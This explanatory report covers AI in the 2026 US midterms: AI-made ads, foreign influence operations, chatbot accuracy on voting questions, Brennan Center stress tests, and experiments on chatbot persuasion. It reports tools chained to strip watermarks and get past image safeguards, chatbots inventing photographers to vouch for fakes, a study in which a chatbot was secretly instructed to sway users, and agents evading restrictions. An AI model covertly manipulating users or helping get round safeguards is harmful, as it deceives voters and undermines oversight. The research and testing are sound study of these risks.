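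*Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, argued that using AI to produce falsehoods more cheaply should matter little, because their reach is limited by demand and attention, which cheaper production doesn't increase. The internet already holds far more falsehoods than anyone reads. Most people see few, and the minority who see many tend to seek them out, often because of strong partisanship or distrust of institutions. The three researchers argued similarly that more convincing AI fakes should matter little, because a real photograph with a false caption costs nothing and already convinces people who want to believe it.

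This argument is strongest for posts that compete for attention on social media. It is weaker for a paid advertisement, because the campaign buys the audience, and for a chatbot's answer, because the user asked for it.

### The expected "first AI election"

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, recalled a lot of talk about a "first AI election" before the American presidential election of 2024. Fact-checkers at PolitiFact later concluded that AI had played no outsized role in spreading misinformation that year. People who wanted to mislead voters mostly used older methods, such as staged images and real images with false descriptions. Campaigns were also wary of AI because they feared a backlash from the media and the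 public.

AI images were still common. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites an estimate that AI had generated about 12% of the images in ordinary users' X posts about the election. Many political uses of AI are not meant to deceive, such as "soft fakes", which are openly artificial, and "deep roasts", which mock a candidate.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found a similar pattern in Taiwan and India, which both held national elections in 2024. Worldwide, fewer people used AI to fake events than researchers had expected, with several important exceptions. In Taiwan and India, people also used AI for politics in other ways that journalists and fact-checkers had not been looking for.

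*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) measured exposure to AI-generated images in Canada's federal election of 28 April 2025. The study collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit over six days. It counted any AI-generated image as a deepfake, including jokes and simple logo edits. Its detector flagged 5.9% of all the images and 7.9% of those on X. The flagged images on X received 0.5% of the views, and the politically harmful ones received 0.1%. A typical AI image drew far less attention than a typical real one, largely because the accounts that posted the most fakes had few followers.

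This is what Simon, Altay and Mercier would predict for the average fake. But fabricated images that could pass for news photographs were rarer and drew more views than most other political fakes. The study left out video and audio, and view counts don't measure whether people believed what they saw.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

By 2026, American campaigns had become much less cautious about using AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content increased over the period, campaigns often did not disclose it, and challengers produced more of it than incumbents.

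Political advertisers then began using AI on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertisements, identifies AI-made ones through news reports, disclaimers and staff checks for AI visuals. By May 2026 it had found 33, with spending of about $20 million. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 by 4 September, and just under $80 million in spending. *The New York Times* put spending at $137 million in mid-October, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave the final total.

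That figure covers the cost of showing the advertisements but not of making them. The Wesleyan count includes any advertisement with known AI content, whether or not it contains a deepfake. The count is certainly too low because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI. The group's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reports that 48% of the known advertisements carried a disclaimer in May. By September, the share had fallen to 31%.

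Deck reported that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. This implies at most about $62,000 in 2024, so the multiple mainly reflects how little AI advertising anyone had identified before. Total political ad spending is a better comparison. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) put it at almost $3 billion by 9 August, so the AI-made advertisements known in early September accounted for less than 3% of the total.

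Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the advertisements in Deck's report. Many placed an opponent beside a divisive Democrat such as Hillary Clinton. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released one in which an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, read his own posts from X. PolitiFact confirmed that the posts were real but the footage was fake, so a fact-checker who looked only at the words would have found nothing false.

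NPR, the American public radio network, headlined its report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). The party that bought most of the ads lost heavily, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won.

Election results alone are weak evidence for that verdict. The Wesleyan Media Project had said that the president's approval was low and voters were worried about the cost of living. Without the advertisements, Republicans might have lost by more, and Talarico might have won by more. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare voters who saw the advertisements with similar voters who did not. They would also need to separate the effect of AI from the effect of advertising, because a campaign without AI would have run an ordinary attack advertisement instead. The results do make a very large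 effect unlikely, since even larger forces on the other side would have to have outweighed it.

A small effect matters most where few people vote. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for his defeat, though a losing candidate is not an impartial judge of why he lost. Local elections also get less news coverage, so fakes are less likely to be corrected quickly.

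### Foreign operations and borrowed credibility

Foreign governments cannot openly buy American campaign advertisements, so their influence operations must reach people in other ways. In October 2026, two of these operations got false material into sources that many people trust.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video posted online, probably made with AI, falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. It had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar falsehood about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

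The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, was also repeating it and citing pages that did not mention the matter. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to a "data void", which occurs when nobody has yet published reliable information about a new claim. Anyone who then searches for the claim finds mainly material from the people who invented it.

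Chatbots have become more exposed to such gaps since they gained live web search. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* found that leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its test questions about the news in August 2024 and none a year later. Over that year, the share of answers repeating a falsehood almost doubled, to 35%. One of the 2025 tests concerned Moldova, shortly before its parliamentary election. The Decoder reported that six of ten chatbots repeated a Storm-1516 story that the parliament's speaker had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

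Chatbots do much better once reliable reports exist. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published at the end of August, describes asking several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All of them rejected the premise, as did AI Overview. Journalists had weeks to report on the monastery but less than a day to report on the Talarico video. A falsehood released during voting can therefore mislead voters before journalists publish the corrections that chatbots depend on.

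The Council on Foreign Relations argues that chatbots made the Russian claim seem authoritative by giving it as an answer, and that they helped it reach a much larger audience. The first effect is plausible, but the second is unproven because NewsGuard's tests didn't measure how many voters asked chatbots about the claim.

The other operation relied on human editors to publish its stories. In October, OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, and real publications printed some of these articles. AI helped with distribution as well as production, since the articles were good enough to get past editors.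 But the number of articles doesn't show how many people read or believed them, and not all the outlets were American, so that number is poor evidence that the operation affected the midterms.

### Chatbots as a source for voters

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them for information about the 2026 midterm elections, and most of those wanted to know about candidates or issues. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll of registered voters in which 15% planned to get political information from chatbots.

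The 8% leaves out people who see AI answers without choosing to. About 60% of Americans say they read AI-generated summaries of search results, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation.

Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe research by Jonathan Nagler on two collections of real chatbot queries. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and far more of these were requests for facts than for judgements such as whom to vote for. However, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that chatbots were recommending candidates.

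The quality of the facts has improved since 2024. Early that year, election officials and AI researchers tested five models and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. AP, which observed the test, reported that chatbots were prone to sending voters to polling places that did not exist. OpenAI had promised to direct people to an official voting site, but none of the GPT-4 answers did so, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*

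Two audits from 2026 seem to disagree about how good chatbots' answers have become. According to Bode and Groome, Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that answers about who may vote, and when, where and how to do so, were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues rated only 71% of English answers accurate and complete.

The gap comes mostly from the audits' different standards for a good answer. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and got 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, and the researchers marked an answer down if it left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. About 16% of the English answers had only this fault. Another 12% were outdated or wrong and could have misled a voter, so 88% had no false statement of that kind. The researchers also deliberately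 chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, where errors are more likely.

Accuracy varied widely by model and language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, while Meta's Muse Spark did so for 61% and twice gave the wrong date for election day. Every model did worse in Spanish, and the overall rate was 55%, compared with 71% in English. Greene also found lower accuracy in Spanish. Voters who depend on Spanish are therefore at higher risk of getting a wrong or incomplete answer than any national average suggests.

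If every adult in Pew's 8% had asked one question about how to vote, and 12% of the answers could mislead, roughly 1% of adults would have received a misleading answer. Most of the 8% wanted information about candidates instead, and many would have checked elsewhere, so the number who lost a vote was probably far smaller. But search summaries could raise the number of misleading answers, and users may not have found the official correction. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

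Companies can avoid errors by making chatbots refuse election questions, but this leaves people without an answer. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of chatbots and European elections, found that Gemini answered only 2% of election questions. ChatGPT answered most of them, but it stated that no EU country makes voting in EU elections compulsory, although Belgium and Luxembourg do.

### The Brennan Center's tests

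Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested whether AI tools would endorse false claims about American elections, produce fake evidence for those claims, and recognise that evidence as fake, with sharply different results.

Researchers tested how six chatbots respond to false election claims by posing as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories, using the biographies and social media posts of real election deniers. They made claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens, and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every claim. Norden had expected them to give in, since chatbots tend to flatter their users. The chatbots did flatter the users, often by praising their patriotism, but still presented the evidence.

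De la Fuente and colleagues found similar results with five leading questions per state. No model affirmed the false claims in more than 4% of its English answers. People have published rebuttals of these familiar claims for years, so the finding does not apply to a new accusation against a candidate.

The details were less reliable. Half the answers in the Brennan Center's test contained a factual error or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Some citations were broken links to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

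To test image generation, the researchers first asked chatbots how to make convincing fakes, and all of them helped. They then asked for 100 ready-made prompts. Most chatbots refused, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote them all. When the researchers gave the prompts to a range of AI tools, every tool produced some convincing false content, including a fake federal memo about millions of ineligible voters and a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive.

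Safeguards often failed because users could combine tools. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only with a watermark labeling it fictional, but a faster version then removed the watermark. Runway's video tool replaced the ballots in a scene of ballot tampering with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back.

The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated, and some invented a supposedly real event or photographer to explain the picture. In a trial by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, most models also identified an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. According to Norden, Gemini improved in August by reading the hidden data that marks an image as AI-made. That helps only when the data is present and the chatbot can read it, and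 one company's tool may not recognise another's marks.

The Center repeated the image-generation test in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real improvement at only one of the companies behind six image generators. ChatGPT had started answering requests about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April.

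These tests show that fake images are easy to make and that chatbots are poor at helping voters spot them. They do not measure how many people made or saw such images.

### Votes, trust and the person depicted

Most of the argument about AI and elections is about whether AI changes votes. AI can also damage trust or harm the person shown in a fake, even if nobody votes differently.

A finding of no effect on votes usually means that researchers could not detect an average effect across many voters. This is reassuring about the overall result, but a small effect in a close local race is still possible. The finding is also weak evidence about trust, because a voter who recognises every fake will vote as before but may start to doubt genuine recordings.

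Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research that deepfakes are more likely to reduce general trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about a candidate. Election officials share this worry. Bode and Groome name the possible loss of public trust as one of their two main concerns about AI. To test whether AI reduces trust, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly and separate AI's effect from other causes. Norden says that the president and his administration also repeat falsehoods about elections, so a fall in trust after the midterms would not by itself be evidence that AI caused it.

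A fake can harm the person it depicts without changing public opinion. Talarico's campaign told PolitiFact that his opponents were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI", and his victory did not undo that. A false accusation of misconduct can stay online long after the election, and people who know the candidate may remember it. Candidates at least have staff and public attention to help them respond. In the Brennan Center's tests, AI tools sometimes added real officials to fake scenes of election fraud without being asked. About 30% of election officials in the Center's regular surveys report threats, abuse or harassment because of their work. Those threats have many causes besides AI, but an official who appears in a convincing fake image of fraud could be in danger whoever wins.

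## How far AI can change political opinions

AI can affect an election by persuading voters to support a candidate, even without fake images or wrong polling dates. In experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot has moved political opinions further than campaign advertisements usually do. But when researchers hid the persuasion inside eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, opinions barely moved. The danger therefore depends on both how well chatbots argue and how often voters have persuasive conversations with them.

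### How researchers measure persuasion

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a typical design. Each participant rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. A chatbot argued for the other side over several rounds of messages, and the participant then rated the claim again. A control group rated the same kind of claim but talked with the chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

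The control group is necessary because ratings change even without persuasion. Someone who answers 80 may answer 74 ten minutes later for no particular reason. Most experiments assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average apart from the conversation. If the group the chatbot tried to persuade moves 12 points towards its side and the control group moves 2, the estimated effect of the conversation is 10 points.

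That figure is an average, and few people may have moved by about that much. Moore and colleagues asked 84 people for a new rating after every message. About half barely changed their ratings, while the others shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back.

Researchers report the results in three units, which are easy to mix up. Some studies give points on a 0–100 scale. Others count how many people support a policy before and after, so a person who moves one step, from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree", counts as a full convert. Results in this unit usually look larger. The third unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely opinions are spread, which lets readers compare studies that used different scales. Researchers commonly call an effect of 0.2 SD small.

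### What one conversation can do

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, they had more than 2,300 people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections, and the chatbots moved people who opposed a candidate about 10 points towards that candidate.

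Americans' opinions may have shifted less because most already had firm views about Trump. A further test in Massachusetts supports this explanation. About 500 people there talked to chatbots about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reported that their opinions shifted the most of all. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade.

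A shift of a few points does not usually change a vote. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that a chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate, but not their view of their own candidate (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that about one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). About a third of the American effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

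*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* alongside the *Nature* paper, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Across all the versions tested, the chatbots shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

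Making models larger or using personal data to tailor their arguments made them only slightly more persuasive, though many people had expected the danger to come from these changes. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Tailoring added less than half a point on average, even when the model had the participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

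The two studies disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text written by the same model. The second result is stronger evidence because the British samples were very large, and a difference of a few points is easy to miss in a small study.

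Instructions and later training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade the participant most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, as high as the older GPT-4o's. Some models of this size run on a laptop, so safeguards at the largest companies cannot keep persuasive chatbots away from a determined campaign or foreign state.

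The most effective instruction told the model to give as many facts and as much evidence as possible. The newer GPT-4o then made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Rand attributes the drop to chatbots eventually running out of accurate claims when they have to keep producing more.

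When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conversations the chatbot made about 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, so a participant read six or seven false or misleading statements in a few minutes, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The falsehoods do not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims. This is slightly encouraging, because it means a chatbot that sticks to facts can be as persuasive as one that makes things up. The inaccuracy is still a problem for voters, who cannot check 22 claims during a chat. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues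 studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

### Human advocates and political action

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested chatbots and video advertisements in the same experiment. This avoids the risk of comparing chatbots with advertisements from an older study that had different participants and questions. They randomly assigned Americans to watch a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college tuition, or to discuss the proposal with one of four leading models. The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points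 on average.

The chatbots also did better on raising the minimum wage, at 13.6 points against 5.9, but this comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, and Chen and colleagues had to use an adjusted result from an earlier study. In both comparisons, people watched a video for at most a minute, while the chatbot wrote about 600 words and replied to objections. The results show that a chatbot conversation is more persuasive than a short video, but not that it is more persuasive than a good canvasser given the same amount of time.

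In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. There was an exception to the rule about facts: the instruction to give plenty of information, copied from the British study, cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. A campaign therefore cannot assume that a method that works with one model will work with another.

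Unlike these studies, which all measured stated opinions, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did. Models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effect on donations was small, at about eight pence more per person.

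The chatbot versions that changed the most opinions differed from those that collected the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, although it still added 16.2 points. Combining all the methods, including asking people to plan exactly when they would act, added 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Campaigns similarly distinguish between converting opponents and getting their own supporters to vote.

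Opinion surveys are therefore an incomplete guide to the risk, since a chatbot could affect an election by mobilising one side without changing anybody's mind. But these experiments did not test whether chatbots can get people to register to vote or queue at a polling station, which takes far more effort than signing an online petition.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all of this research, the researchers chose a political subject and paid people to discuss it. Participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Outside an experiment, people ask chatbots for recipes and help with spreadsheets, and a company that wanted to influence them would have to bring politics into those conversations.

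Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of persuasion. They built a chatbot service similar to the commercial ones, with web search, voice and a phone version, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. Participants used the service for four weeks to get used to it, and on 4 August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

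- For 1,422 people, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It could do so at most once per conversation, and briefly.
- For 1,106 people, the chatbot had no such instructions.
- The remaining 632 people used the same unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

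The researchers chose basic income because it should have been an easy case. Few Americans have fixed opinions about it, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation. Even so, only a third of the first group had come across the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and by the end 60% had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

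| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words in sentences that named basic income (hidden) or in the whole argument (open) | 54 | 212 |
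| Time of measurement | End of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

Velez and colleagues call the hidden effect small but statistically significant. It passes the one-sided test they registered in advance, but its 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well) just touches zero. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect. The estimate of one percentage point is even less certain, with a range from −1.6 to 3.7.

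The open conversation shows that these participants were not unusually hard to persuade. Their opinions moved by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about 12% of its length, which is close to the 9.4 points out of 100 in the British experiments. Hidden instructions like these can also change opinions. In an earlier trial on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media, and a similar instruction to present it favourably moved opinions by 0.168 SD. More than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

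The experiment has several limits. It tested one issue on a platform that participants had known for only a month, and the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. Participants had also agreed at the start that they might see persuasive information. Velez and colleagues think some of these features made persuasion easier than usual, since payment produced more conversations and people don't usually take sides by party on basic income. Other features made persuasion harder, since the researchers gave the model a deliberately restrained instruction, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it. The first effect was so small that the researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

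### From one conversation to an electorate

Three numbers determine how far AI persuasion moves a whole population:

average shift in the population = share of people exposed × effect on each exposed person × net direction

Net direction is the share of persuasion that pushes one way minus the share that pushes the other. It is 1 if every chatbot argues for the same side, 0.2 if the split is 60 to 40, and 0 if the split is even.

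Velez and colleagues measured movement towards whichever side the chatbot had argued, so net direction is 1 in their result. Dividing the effect by the share exposed gives the effect per exposed person:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This estimate assumes that the hidden instructions affected people only through conversations that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues' own estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068 SD. They counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and the instructions raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points.

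Low exposure explains only part of the gap between the hidden message and the open conversation. If everyone in the first group had seen the hidden message, its effect would have risen from 0.034 to about 0.06 SD. The open conversation's effect, 0.36 SD, would still have been about six times as large.

Much of the remaining difference is probably because a sentence or two about basic income in a chat about household bills is a much weaker argument than a conversation devoted to it. Repetition did not make up for this. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. Some of the difference may also be because the effect faded before the survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect per exposed person was 0.14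 SD, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The direction of persuasion matters as much as its strength. The chatbot argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519, because more participants supported it. If both arguments had worked equally well, the group's overall opinion would have moved by only about 0.01 SD, even though individuals on both sides had shifted.

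In the Pew survey, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms, which can serve as an estimate of the share exposed in an election. Suppose each of them had a persuasive conversation and moved 4 points on a 100-point scale, about as far as likely Trump voters moved in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

| Assumption | Calculation | Average shift, out of 100 |
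|---|---|---|
| Every chatbot pushes the same way | 0.08 × 4 × 1 | 0.32 points |
| The persuasion splits 60 to 40 | 0.08 × 4 × 0.2 | 0.06 points |
| The two sides cancel out | 0.08 × 4 × 0 | 0 |
| Half of all adults have the conversation, and it always pushes the same way | 0.50 × 4 × 1 | 2 points |

These points measure preference, not votes, but Rand's finding that one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention allows a rough conversion. One twenty-fifth of 8% of adults is 0.32% of adults. If all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 0.64 percentage points, which would decide only a very close race.

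Most of the assumptions in the first row lean towards a larger effect. Most people who ask a chatbot about an election want facts, and the 4-point shift was among people who opposed the candidate. Across all American participants, the shift was 2 to 3 points. If the conversation took place a month before election day, much of the shift would also have faded by then. But the 8% leaves out AI summaries in search results, and no experiment described here measured how far those summaries shift opinions.

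### Why the danger may be overstated

Persuasive conversations are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of them, and users asked for advice on how to vote in only one in 10,000. Hackenburg and colleagues had named attention as perhaps the most important limit on their *Science* results, because few people may choose to sit through a long, fact-filled political argument. Rand likewise called it a high bar to get people to engage with a persuasive chatbot at all.

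People who do raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged, and Velez and colleagues note that their opinions are usually the hardest to change. In an experiment, participants hear from the chatbot last before taking the survey, but voters later encounter opposing views from advertisements, news reports and friends.

AI also persuades people less when they suspect it of political bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. The warning cut persuasion by 28%, and people who saw it wrote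 more and argued back more. Suspicion is only a partial defence, since most of the effect survived even a warning designed to destroy trust. However, the results of experiments from 2024 and 2025 may become harder to repeat as politicians increasingly accuse chatbots of bias.

Hidden persuasion also has a commercial cost. Participants in the eight-week experiment were more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were only about 0.12 standard deviations, and participants did not use the service less. But they were paid to use it, so the experiment could not show how many ordinary customers would have left.

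The evidence gives good reason to doubt that a few hidden instructions could swing a national election, but it is much less reassuring when one of the three numbers in the formula is unusually high.

### Where small effects could still matter

American campaigns spend billions on political advertising, though Vargiu and Nai put its effect at less than one percentage point of the vote. Velez and colleagues describe their hidden effect as comparable to that of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view a candidate. A chatbot that achieved the same result at little extra cost would be worth using in any race that might finish within a point.

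AI persuasion changes individual voters' opinions most when they have not made up their minds. It shifted opinions on the Massachusetts ballot measure by more than 10 points, compared with 2 or 3 in the presidential race. With 8% of adults exposed and all the persuasion going one way, a 10-point shift among them would average 0.8 points across all adults. Referendums on unfamiliar questions and local races between little-known candidates are therefore more vulnerable to AI persuasion than a presidential election.

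Control of a dominant chatbot would raise the other two numbers together. Rival campaigns largely cancel each other out, but a company whose chatbot most people used could push all its users the same way. In May 2025, xAI's Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode showed that a change in a chatbot's behaviour can reach many users quickly, and that they easily notice a crude attempt to influence them.

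A subtler attempt would look more like the eight-week experiment. If the half of American adults who use chatbots all responded as the participants did, the 1-point change in support for basic income would amount to half a point among all adults. The estimate is uncertain, and the true figure could be zero or almost two points. The effect would probably be smaller in an election between familiar parties, though it might be larger if the company had trained the model to persuade.

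Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could catch such a company, because hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Auditors could ask the chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers. This would work well against a lasting bias that affects every user, but less well if the chatbot tried to persuade only certain users, or did so only in the last days before a vote, when auditors might not publish their findings in time.

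Open persuasion avoids the weakness of hidden messages. A party could invite voters to question its chatbot about its policies, and each conversation could have roughly the full effect measured in the experiments. It would be hard to get opponents and undecided voters to start talking. A party's own supporters are easier to reach, and they were the people chatbots most often persuaded to sign petitions. If the same held for voting, the largest effect of AI persuasion could be on turnout, which surveys of political opinion would not detect.

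## Why the two concerns use different standards of proof

Elections recur, so researchers can count the false claims made in one campaign, compare forecasts with the result and improve their methods before the next. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be left to learn from it. The case for worrying about it rests on argument, expert judgement and partial signs, such as AI agents that evade their restrictions. People who ask how much harm has been demonstrated will find that case weak, while those who ask how much risk is tolerable may find it strong enough to act on.

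### Where a probability comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past car accidents among similar drivers, and a card player can calculate from the known rules of the game. Asteroid researchers combine the two approaches, using records of thousands of small impacts and the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a catastrophic impact occurs. A forecaster who has neither past cases nor a reliable theory can only offer a judgement and point to a good track record.

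Election forecasters soon acquire a track record. If they consistently favoured incumbents, people would notice within a few elections. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have instead tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps anyone estimate the chance of building a superintelligence or losing control of it.

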